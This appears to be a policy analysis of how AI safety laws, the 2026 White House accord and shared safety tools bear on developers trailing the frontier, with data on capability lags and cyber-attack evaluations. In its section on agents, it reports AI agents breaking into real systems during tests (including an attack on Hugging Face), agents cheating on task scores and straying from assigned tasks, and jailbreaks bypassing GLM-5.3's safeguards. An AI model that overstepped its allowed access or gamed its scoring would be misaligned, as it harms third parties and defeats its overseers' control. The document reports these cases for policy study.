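| Developer | Revenue over $500 million? | Over 10^26 operations (California, New York)? | Over 10^25 operations (EU)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes, with SpaceX as an affiliate | Yes, judging by its compliance documents | Yes |
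| Mistral | No in 2025 | Not disclosed | Mistral Large 2 would be, if it trained on more than about 13.6 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek | Publishes no accounts | V3 was far below | V3 was below |
| Moonshot | Publishes no accounts | K2 was far below | K2 was below |

The Chinese models in the table are old, and their successors may well exceed the European threshold. V3 would have exceeded it if trained on slightly more than three times as much data. The American threshold is much higher, and it will miss fast followers because they need less computing to match an earlier model. If the computing needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated its cost does, a model that took 10^26 operations can be matched with 2.5 × 10^25 a year later and about 6 × 10^24 the year after that. The follower's model would then be as dangerous as one the laws covered two years earlier,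 but fall below both thresholds.

There is a reasonable case for leaving such a company out. If other companies' models are now more capable, its model adds less to what criminals can already get, and heavy paperwork could put a small firm out of business. But the first reason assumes that criminals can already get the model's abilities elsewhere, or that those abilities are harmless. If the leaders kept a dangerous ability behind filters, a follower that releases the same ability openly adds a great deal to what criminals can get.

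Enforcement is even harder when the developer is abroad and its weights can be downloaded. DeepSeek has no obvious American assets for a state to seize, and the duties fall on the developer, not on an American company that merely hosts its weights. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but this wouldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

xAI is therefore the challenger that these laws reach most fully, and it has responded to them. As its company history shows, it revised its framework for California and later borrowed terms from the EU's code. Fines don't explain all of this. California's are trivial for a company of xAI's size, though the AI Act's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide revenue would cost a company with $3 billion in revenue $90 million.

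The Commission has been able to impose those European fines on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents, test models itself and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. Its investigation of Grok's images began earlier, under the Digital Services Act. Four months is a short time for a first case under the new powers, given that Ofcom had no provisional finding after nine months.

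### The White House accord

The American federal government has chosen to rely on promises from AI companies rather than on law. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Meta and xAI, two challengers with much weaker safety grades than the leaders, thus accepted the same one-page text. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral did not sign it.

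Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems get fixed. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could pick an undemanding auditor and still comply. With open-weight models, a company can monitor deployment only for the copies it hosts itself.

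The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. A few days later, he set up the force, a federal body under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that nothing published at that point gave it a role in enforcing the pledge. But the conservative site RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying, after the first meeting in October, that the force had set out a path for making sure the companies carried out the accord.

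The task force met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the end of 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will check that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance. The task force's report on the risks of AI and what role the government should have in regulating it is due at about the same time, 120 days after Trump announced the task force.

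These dates give xAI specific tasks that its own framework did not require. The government can also press the company informally, because SpaceX depends on federal contracts. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials are willing to use contracts to apply pressure, but so far they have done so against a company they thought had too many restrictions, and they bought Grok during a scandal. xAI may reasonably doubt that it would lose any business over a weak audit.

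Gan instead criticizes the accord for doing nothing about the speed of development. In the main scenario of Gan's model, forcing each of three racing labs to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1 percent. These figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check, including how well safety research works, but they give a reason to think that audits alone would leave most of the pressure to race in place. However, a limit on speed would be much harder to agree on, and the six signatories could hardly impose one on DeepSeek.

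## Whether defection behind the frontier matters for catastrophic risk

DeepSeek is free to ignore what the accord's signatories agree to, but this may matter less than it seems because its models are weaker than the leading companies'. If only the most capable models can cause a catastrophe, a careless company behind the frontier mainly endangers its own customers.

Such a company could still contribute to a catastrophe in three ways. Someone could misuse its model to attack a power grid or make a pathogen. The company or its users could lose control of the model, so that an AI agent does serious harm nobody asked for. Or the company could push a leading company into taking more risks, even if it does no damage itself.

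Being behind the frontier affects these dangers differently. A criminal only needs a model good enough for the crime, even if better ones exist. Loss of control will probably appear first in the leaders' models, since an agent has to be skilled to do much harm before anyone stops it. Pressure on leaders grows as the challenger gets closer. All three dangers depend heavily on the capability lag, the time a given challenger takes to reach a level of capability after the frontier does.

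### How far behind the challengers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. For each day from January to late May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model with the leaders' earlier models and found an average lag of four months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking and reports a lag of four to seven months. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in general capability when it came out in April.

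More recently, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied a hacking version of Epoch AI's index to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the releases of an open-weight model and the first closed model with the same score.

| Source | Challenger's model | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model each day | General | 4 months |
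| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, its estimate of the average lag would rise from four months to six.

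The choice of tests affects the estimated lag even more. In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro was about as good as two-month-old models. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months by including tests whose questions aren't public, which developers can't easily train on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, shows the same pattern, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies sometimes run open-weight models badly.

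The lag also grows between releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate for general capability rose slightly from an average of three months between 2023 and late 2025. These figures probably understate the leaders' advantage, since they leave out the leaders' unreleased models.

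A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

### What Kimi K3 could do

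Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026 and planned to make downloadable by 27 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of two tests.

The first was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven.

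The second was ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known flaws in Chrome into attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result is a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 produced none for the 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20.

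Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The American models' scores come from versions without the public filters, as they did in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2.

The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. That would be enough for a lot of ordinary crime, but shutting down a power grid would be much harder.

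The first model to finish this simulation did so in April 2026, so Kimi K3 was about three months behind. That gap is shorter than most of the estimates above because finishing once is an easy standard. If the standard were finishing six times out of ten, or producing a single full exploit, Kimi K3 wouldn't have caught up.

Unreliability is less of an obstacle for a criminal who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts give about a 90 percent chance. A model that succeeds seven times out of ten needs only two attempts to reach about 90 percent. In practice, the attempts might all fail for the same reason, and a well-defended company would probably notice them long before the 22nd attempt.

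The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at exploits may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few examples of that work to train on. If this is right, a leader's safeguards also slow down the followers that copy it. But the accusation is unproven, and Z.ai released an open-weight model with much stronger hacking skills soon afterwards.

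### Why a lagging developer may matter less

New dangers usually appear first in a leader's model, while the leader still controls who can use it. Governments and other companies can then learn about the danger before it spreads. Fudenberg and Koh assume an extreme version of this idea, in which only the most capable firm creates risk.

Defenders can also use the time before the challengers catch up. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated attacks by itself. The companies used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a report by Anthropic staff (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

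A study summarized in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* tried to measure this benefit by comparing 13 large American firms that had early access with 267 Chinese technology firms that Anthropic had barred. The American firms each disclosed about 36 more flaws a month than the comparison predicted, on a base of 29. When they were compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the increase was only about 40 percent. The benefit looks real, but its size is uncertain, partly because Anthropic chose the 13 firms, which might have been about to find more flaws anyway.

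Defenders still have an advantage when a challenger catches up with an old model, because those who work with the leaders have a newer one by then. The newer model may find flaws that the challenger's model misses. Small organisations can also use the challenger's model to check their own systems cheaply.

### How long the head start lasts

The reply is that the harm a model can do depends on its absolute ability. A model that could help black out a city in April could still do so in September, unless someone had fixed the weaknesses it exploits. The leaders would have better models by then, but those wouldn't protect the city by themselves.

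The events after the release of Mythos Preview show how long such a window can be:

- **April 2026:** Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to selected defenders.
- **14 August:** Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and at first gave it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).
- **29 September:** Fasano and colleagues reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards, and that simple techniques got past the existing ones in 64 to 100 percent of tests.

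The window therefore lasted about five months at most. Z.ai's period of restricted access lengthened it slightly, and is a small sign that a challenger can copy how a leader releases a dangerous model.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to make GLM-5.3 sound alarming, but other testers also found it capable. The security firm Irregular reported that it completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's estimate suggests that it may still have been weaker than Mythos Preview, since six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced that model. A challenger can thus acquire a dangerous ability, such as building a complete attack, before it matches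 the leader that had it first.

Whether five months is long enough depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find. Suppose they find 10,000 flaws at a steady rate over 150 days, and each takes 60 days to fix on everyone's computers. When the unguarded model arrives on day 150, only the 6,000 flaws found in the first 90 days will be fixed. If the lag were 100 days, only the flaws found in the first 40 days would be fixed, or about 2,700. Shortening the lag by a third therefore cuts the number of fixed flaws by more than half, and with a lag of 60 days or less, none would be fixed. The 60-day repair time is invented, but many organisations are slow to install updates.

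Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that an open-weight model can turn a published fix into a working attack before users have received the update. Defenders who fix thousands of flaws quickly therefore need to deliver the updates quickly too.

The window can't reopen once it closes because, as UK AISI points out, a developer can't withdraw weights it has released. A lagging company that keeps its weights private can still correct a mistake, so it is less dangerous than an equally careless one that publishes them.

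Open-weight models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. V4 Pro got less far in each attempt, and repeated attempts don't help if a model can't complete a necessary step. But the low price makes it practical to attack many weak targets at once.

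Later tests found a smaller gap. In two simulated attacks run by the evaluation company Vals, a DeepSeek model met 73 percent of the objectives and an OpenAI model available only to approved users met 81 percent, according to Mediafax. In the harder simulation, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27. Restricting a model protects people much less if anyone can download one that is almost as capable.

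### A head start against a pathogen

All of this evidence concerns hacking, and a head start is probably less useful against biological weapons. Five months would rarely be enough to develop, test and distribute a vaccine against a new disease, and defenders wouldn't know which disease to prepare for. They could use the time to screen DNA orders better or stockpile protective equipment, but those measures help against only some attacks.

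We also don't know how far behind the challengers are in biology. UK AISI warns that its results for hacking don't apply to other abilities. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent on FrontierScience, a set of difficult science problems, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5 and 83 for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which tests hacking, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview 57. GLM-5.2 was much closer to Mythos Preview on science questions than on hacking. But answering science questions isn't the same as helping a novice in a laboratory, so we can't tell from these scores whether GLM-5.2 would make a biological attack more likely.

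A challenger's lag reduces the risk of misuse most when the leaders share what they learn and defenders can act on it quickly. Those conditions partly hold for software. For pathogens, the safeguards on the challenger's own model matter more, because others can do less before the challenger catches up.

### Agents that broke into real systems

The known cases of AI agents breaking into real computer systems in 2026 mainly involved agents from the leading developers. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR later reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. One of the models had published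 a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency.

Challengers' models have also escaped from tests. The article about GLM-5.3's release mentions discoveries by independent security researchers, and one of the reports it links to is about Kimi K3. But no recorded incident involving a challenger's model is as large as the attack on Hugging Face.

These cases are evidence that leaders meet new dangers first. They also show that keeping to safety norms doesn't guarantee control, since OpenAI and Anthropic get the best grades in the AI Safety Index. For now, anyone worried about losing control of AI has at least as much reason to examine the leaders' testing as what DeepSeek leaves out of its reports.

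Leaders might appear more often in the record for other reasons too. They run more agents, test them on harder tasks and publish more, and they may be better at noticing when something goes wrong. Suppose a leader runs ten times as many risky tests as a challenger, and the agents escape equally often per test. If the leader reports every escape and the challenger reports one in five, the public will hear of 50 escapes at the leader for each one at the challenger. We can't tell from the known cases whose agents are more likely to escape.

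Tests of how agents behave allow a better comparison. The security company Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat to get a good score on a task, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Anthropic's latest models in 4.1 percent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Google is again an exception among the leaders, since its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent.

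This kind of cheating may be relevant to loss of control. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. An agent that cheats on a coding exercise has shown that it will ignore what its users intended in order to score well, though it won't necessarily break into another company to do so.

Other tests show similar signs. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found more of the planted flaws than any closed model in the comparison. It also strayed from its assigned task most often, in at least 4.5 percent of cases, compared with below 2.5 percent for the other models. Such an agent might probe other networks when a company uses it to check its own.

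The challengers' behavior will matter more as their models become more capable. If they are four to eight months behind, models about as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would become freely available between November 2026 and March 2027. OpenAI could stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, but a downloaded model may run on a private server with nobody watching it. But few private users could afford to run 1,200 agents at once, and challengers can learn from what OpenAI and METR published about the attack.

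### What a close follower costs the leaders

The size of the lag also determines how much a leader risks by slowing down. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public models by 64 days when it was released, while CAISI estimated an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic's six-week delay equals about two-thirds of the first lag but only about a sixth of the second.

A delay can also shorten the defenders' head start. Suppose a leader would have reached a dangerous ability in January and a challenger will reach it in June. If the leader waits until mid-February and the challenger doesn't slow down, defenders have three and a half months to prepare instead of five. The leader may still be right to wait, because it can use the time to make its model safer. If the challenger depends on copying the leader's models, the delay will slow the challenger too, and defenders may lose no preparation time.

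## Sharing safety tools to make compliance cheaper

A challenger whose model develops a dangerous ability a few months after the leaders' models may skip safety tests and filters because it can't afford them. Leaders, governments and non-profits can reduce the cost by giving their tools away, and several already do. Free tools also make it easier to tell whether a company skips safeguards because it lacks the resources or because it is unwilling to use them.

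### Which costs sharing can reduce

According to Askell and colleagues, the costs of careful development include data, testing, research, slower releases, weaker performance and lost profit from products a company decides not to build. In the invented example below, a challenger spends $100 million a year on computing power to answer users' requests, and loses $50 million in sales for each month it holds a model back.

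| Cost | Without shared tools | With shared tools | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and tooling | $20 million | $5 million | The company adapts existing tests and filters |
| Staff | $10 million | $8 million | Someone still has to run the tests and judge the results |
| Delay | $50 million | $40 million | Ready-made tests save about six days of a month |
| Computing power for filters | $20 million | $10 million | A smaller shared filter does part of the work |
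| Customers lost to refusals | $10 million | $8 million | A better filter blocks fewer harmless requests |
| Total | $110 million | $71 million | |

Sharing safety tools cuts the cost of tooling by three-quarters but the total cost of compliance by only about a third, and delay then accounts for more than half of the remaining cost. Each new model needs its own tests. DeepSeek, for example, couldn't learn from a laboratory trial of Claude whether its own model could help someone make a pathogen.

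The computing cost in the example is realistic. It matches OpenAI's estimate for its own monitoring. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early set of filters added 23.7 percent to computing costs and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

An open-weight developer may face a burden larger than any cost in the table, because it may have to keep a dangerous model's weights private. Only a safeguard that still works after users modify the model could let it release the weights.

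### Test suites

UK AISI released Inspect, a toolkit for testing AI models, in May 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, decides how the model will attempt them (for instance, with or without tools) and chooses a scoring rule. Inspect runs the test and keeps a detailed log. The tester can repeat the test on another company's model by changing the model's name in the command. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

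The savings can be large for a small team. Apollo Research dropped its own testing system after a three-month trial of Inspect, which had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". The playbook explains how to do work that Inspect leaves out, such as isolating untrusted code, controlling what researchers spend on access to models, and running the largest open-weight models. A challenger still has to pay for the computers and hire the engineers.

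Anthropic's Petri tests a model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. The tester writes a short description of a scenario. An AI model called the auditor then acts it out with the model under test over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript for problems such as deception or cooperation with misuse. *Petri* (2025) reports a first trial of 111 scenarios on 14 frontier models. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and ways to make the tests harder for models to recognise.

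A company might distrust a test that its competitor controls. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people across the industry will see the results as neutral.

Petri's scores are better for comparing models than for setting a pass mark. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) cites a finding by Petri's developers that absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios, while relative scores remain informative. A challenger could use Petri to check whether a new model behaves worse than its previous one, but a promise to stay below a fixed score would mean little.

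Petri also works only as well as the model used as its auditor, and the strongest auditors are the leaders' own models. A challenger without access to those models can still get some use out of Petri. *When No Benchmark Exists* ran it on local models, comparing ordinary versions with versions that had their refusals removed, and at least some of Petri's scores passed the paper's checks.

### Filters, training methods and warnings

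Meta gives away Llama Guard, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe under a list of hazards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy written by the company using it and reasons about whether a message breaks that policy. The company can change the rules without retraining the model, but the reasoning takes extra computing power. Both tools save a company from collecting thousands of labeled examples, though it would still need biologists to decide which questions about pathogens are dangerous.

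Companies can also share a method without sharing the product. *Constitutional Classifiers* explains how Anthropic wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a model generate examples of both, and trained filters on those examples. A challenger can follow the same steps if it has a good enough model to generate them.

Some knowledge is too sensitive to publish, such as a new jailbreak that works on several companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up in July 2023, gives its members a private channel for sharing such knowledge. Under an agreement they all signed in March 2025, members can exchange information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) as examples of weaknesses. The exchange also covers chemical, biological, radiological,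 nuclear and advanced cyber threats, according to the forum's *Progress Update*.

Such a warning could save a member weeks of work on a hosted model. It is less useful to a company that has already released the weights, because the company can't update other people's copies. The exchange also doesn't replace reports to a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued in a May brief that a system that confuses the two may be too broad for anyone to act on or too narrow for proper oversight.

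### Have challengers taken up the tools?

There is little evidence that the best-known challengers use Inspect or Petri. The playbook lists Apollo, METR and government bodies as users of Inspect, but no AI developer. UK AISI's list of extensions includes tools from Anthropic, Hugging Face and Groq, but none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Inspect can test Grok and Mistral's models, but that doesn't show that xAI or Mistral uses it. Companies may use free software without announcing it, so their absence from these lists is weak evidence that they don't use Inspect.

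Meta and Amazon joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, and the Forum's list of announcements up to February 2026 includes no later arrivals. Developers outside the Forum, including some with the weakest safeguards, do not benefit from what members share privately with each other.

Less prominent developers provide better evidence. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model whose developers used Llama Guard 3 to judge toxic text. They also tracked how often the model refused harmless requests, and a person had to approve each version before release. *K2-Horizon* (2026) used a published framework of 88 safety tasks to test six new models, an older one, and two Chinese models for comparison. Each model had 16,458 graded answers, or about 148,000 in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did the grading, which probably cost money even though the tests were free.

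These projects show that developers outside the leading companies will use shared tools. But both are unusually open about their work, and we can't infer much from either about a company that is trying to undercut Anthropic on price.

Some specialists also work for both leaders and challengers. SecureBio developed virology tests with Anthropic, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It also helped xAI with its first framework, which may be why that framework was most specific about biology.

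Chinese developers have used some public safety tools and built others. DeepSeek reported R1's results on public safety benchmarks, including the American HarmBench, with its 2025 article in *Nature*. Alibaba's Qwen team released an open safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, the same year. These tools mainly address harmful requests and answers, not whether a model could help a novice do laboratory work.

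China also has its own shared tests. In July 2025 CAICT, a state research institute, published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It rated nine medium risk and four lower, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous, which may encourage companies to take part but gives them little reason to fear a bad result. Concordia AI launched a second version of its platform for monitoring frontier risks in July 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China reports. Chinese companies may find it easier to adopt a test from CAICT or Concordia AI than one from Anthropic, but outside testing doesn't show that companies run such tests themselves.

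### Safeguards for released weights

A filter on the developer's servers can't screen what people do with weights they have downloaded. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and an honest business may install it, but nobody can make a criminal run it.

The protection would therefore have to be built into the weights. Several research teams have tried to train refusals that survive later retraining. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to the test could make such a safeguard look much stronger or weaker than it was. A challenger that adopted one because of a single good result could badly overestimate the protection it gives.

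Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology texts relevant to weapons and trained models of about 7 billion parameters on the rest. This protection withstood more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

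A challenger can afford to filter its training data, but it has to do so before it trains the model. A fast follower that builds on an existing open-weight model inherits whatever knowledge that model contains. Filtering also doesn't control what a model can look up later. The models in the study were small. Hacking knowledge would probably be harder to filter out, because it is also useful for ordinary programming and for defense.

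Until something better exists, an open-weight developer can at least measure the danger realistically. The Apertus developers tested versions of each candidate model with the refusals removed and gave outside evaluators access to them. OpenAI ran a similar but more demanding test on gpt-oss, in which it retrained the model for dangerous work.

### Trading discoveries for restraint

So far the leaders have given safety tools away without asking for anything in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines when a leader could instead share discoveries in exchange for a laggard's promise to stay out of the most dangerous part of a race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

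In the model, two states do research that costs 1 per period. The research may produce a useful discovery and may also cause a failure that hurts both states. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce transformative AI, which permanently benefits the state that gets it first and harms the other.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader doesn't share the discovery that produces transformative AI. If either side breaks the bargain, they stop cooperating for good.

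In one of the paper's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Winning the race instead of losing it is worth 5 per period. The size of the gap then decides what happens:

- **One discovery:** the laggard refuses, because it has a good chance of winning.
- **Two discoveries:** both accept.
- **Three or more:** the leader refuses.

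A leader that withholds a discovery gains an extra 0.45 per period, but it still suffers from the laggard's failures and runs some risk of losing the race. That risk is small if the laggard is far behind. Accepting saves the laggard the cost of research, but is attractive only if the laggard probably wouldn't have won.

Lower stakes don't necessarily make a deal easier. If winning is worth only 2 per period more than losing, the laggard accepts a deal however far behind it is, but the leader always refuses because it has less to fear from a race. If ordinary discoveries are worth little enough, a distant laggard gives up without a deal, and if they are worth too much, no deal works at any distance.

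Sharing discoveries with the laggard sometimes works where paying it in cash would fail. A laggard that takes cash falls further behind each time the leader makes a discovery, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and refuses the cash. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

The bargain can hold without perfect monitoring. If transformative AI is a long way off, or failures are frequent or severe, a laggard may gain nothing from secret research even when the leader can't detect it. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. That deal may still collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating.

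Stafford and Trager use the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and the final 1968 text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The evidence that this bargain worked is mixed. Some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons, but one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely.

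Today's safety tools would give a leader little leverage in a bargain like this, because it can't threaten to withhold Inspect or Llama Guard from a company that has already downloaded it. The leader would need to offer something scarcer, such as older capability research, cheap access to a hosted model or computing power. The laggard would also have to give up more than careless releases. The model requires it to stop pursuing the most powerful technology, which is a lot to ask of a company whose business is catching up. OpenAI made the opposite kind of promise in 2018, according to Askell and colleagues. It said that if a safety-conscious project came close to artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it.

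### When a safer technology invites more reckless use

Safety tools can also tempt a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risks because somebody else will bear the harm. In risk compensation, the tools do make any given release less dangerous, but developers respond by releasing riskier models.

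The table shows one example from their model of a leader and a laggard racing to deploy a technology. Enmity is fairly low (0.3), and a cautious version of the technology carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. The last column is calculated from their formulas, assuming the two sides settle on the safest equilibrium.

| Risk of disaster from deploying one's most powerful version | What the competitors do | Overall chance of disaster |
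|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy cautiously if the laggard catches up | 3.7% |
| 19% | The leader deploys cautiously; both deploy their most powerful version if the laggard catches up | 9.6% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately | 17% |
| 9% | The same | 9.6% |
| Just over 5% | The same | 5.3% |

Cutting the risk of the most powerful version from 22 to 16 percent makes a disaster more than four times as likely. If the risk starts at 19 percent, researchers would have to get it below about 9 percent to leave everyone better off. If it starts at 16 percent, any improvement helps, because both sides are already deploying their most powerful version.

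Risk compensation outweighs the benefit of a safety improvement when danger is holding competitors back and the improvement is big enough to tempt them to deploy but too small to make the technology safe. It is less of a problem when enmity is high, because rivals who hate losing will deploy a dangerous version anyway.

Most challengers resemble the competitors in the 16 percent row. xAI and DeepSeek release their models with weak safeguards, so a better filter on their hosted services should reduce the danger. The worry applies more to companies that are holding back releases. For example, slightly better misuse detection might persuade Anthropic to end its pause on general releases too soon.

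Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on safer versions of less powerful technology. If challengers release models in the meantime, those models won't benefit from the unshared work. Sharing test suites raises less concern than sharing safeguards because a test doesn't itself make a model safer to release, though an easy test might give a developer false confidence.

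### Competition law, export controls and methods that raise capability

Antitrust law limits what competing companies can share. Askell and colleagues recommend joint safety research only where it promotes competition and complies with that law. In December 2024, US agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines that Askell and colleagues cite. The Frontier Model Forum's members spent about a year working with experts and lawyers to define the scope of their agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing a jailbreak is fairly easy to defend under antitrust law, but Stafford and Trager's bargain would be much harder to defend between companies, because one competitor would be giving another something of value to stay out of a market. Governments would probably have to negotiate it or give the companies legal protection.

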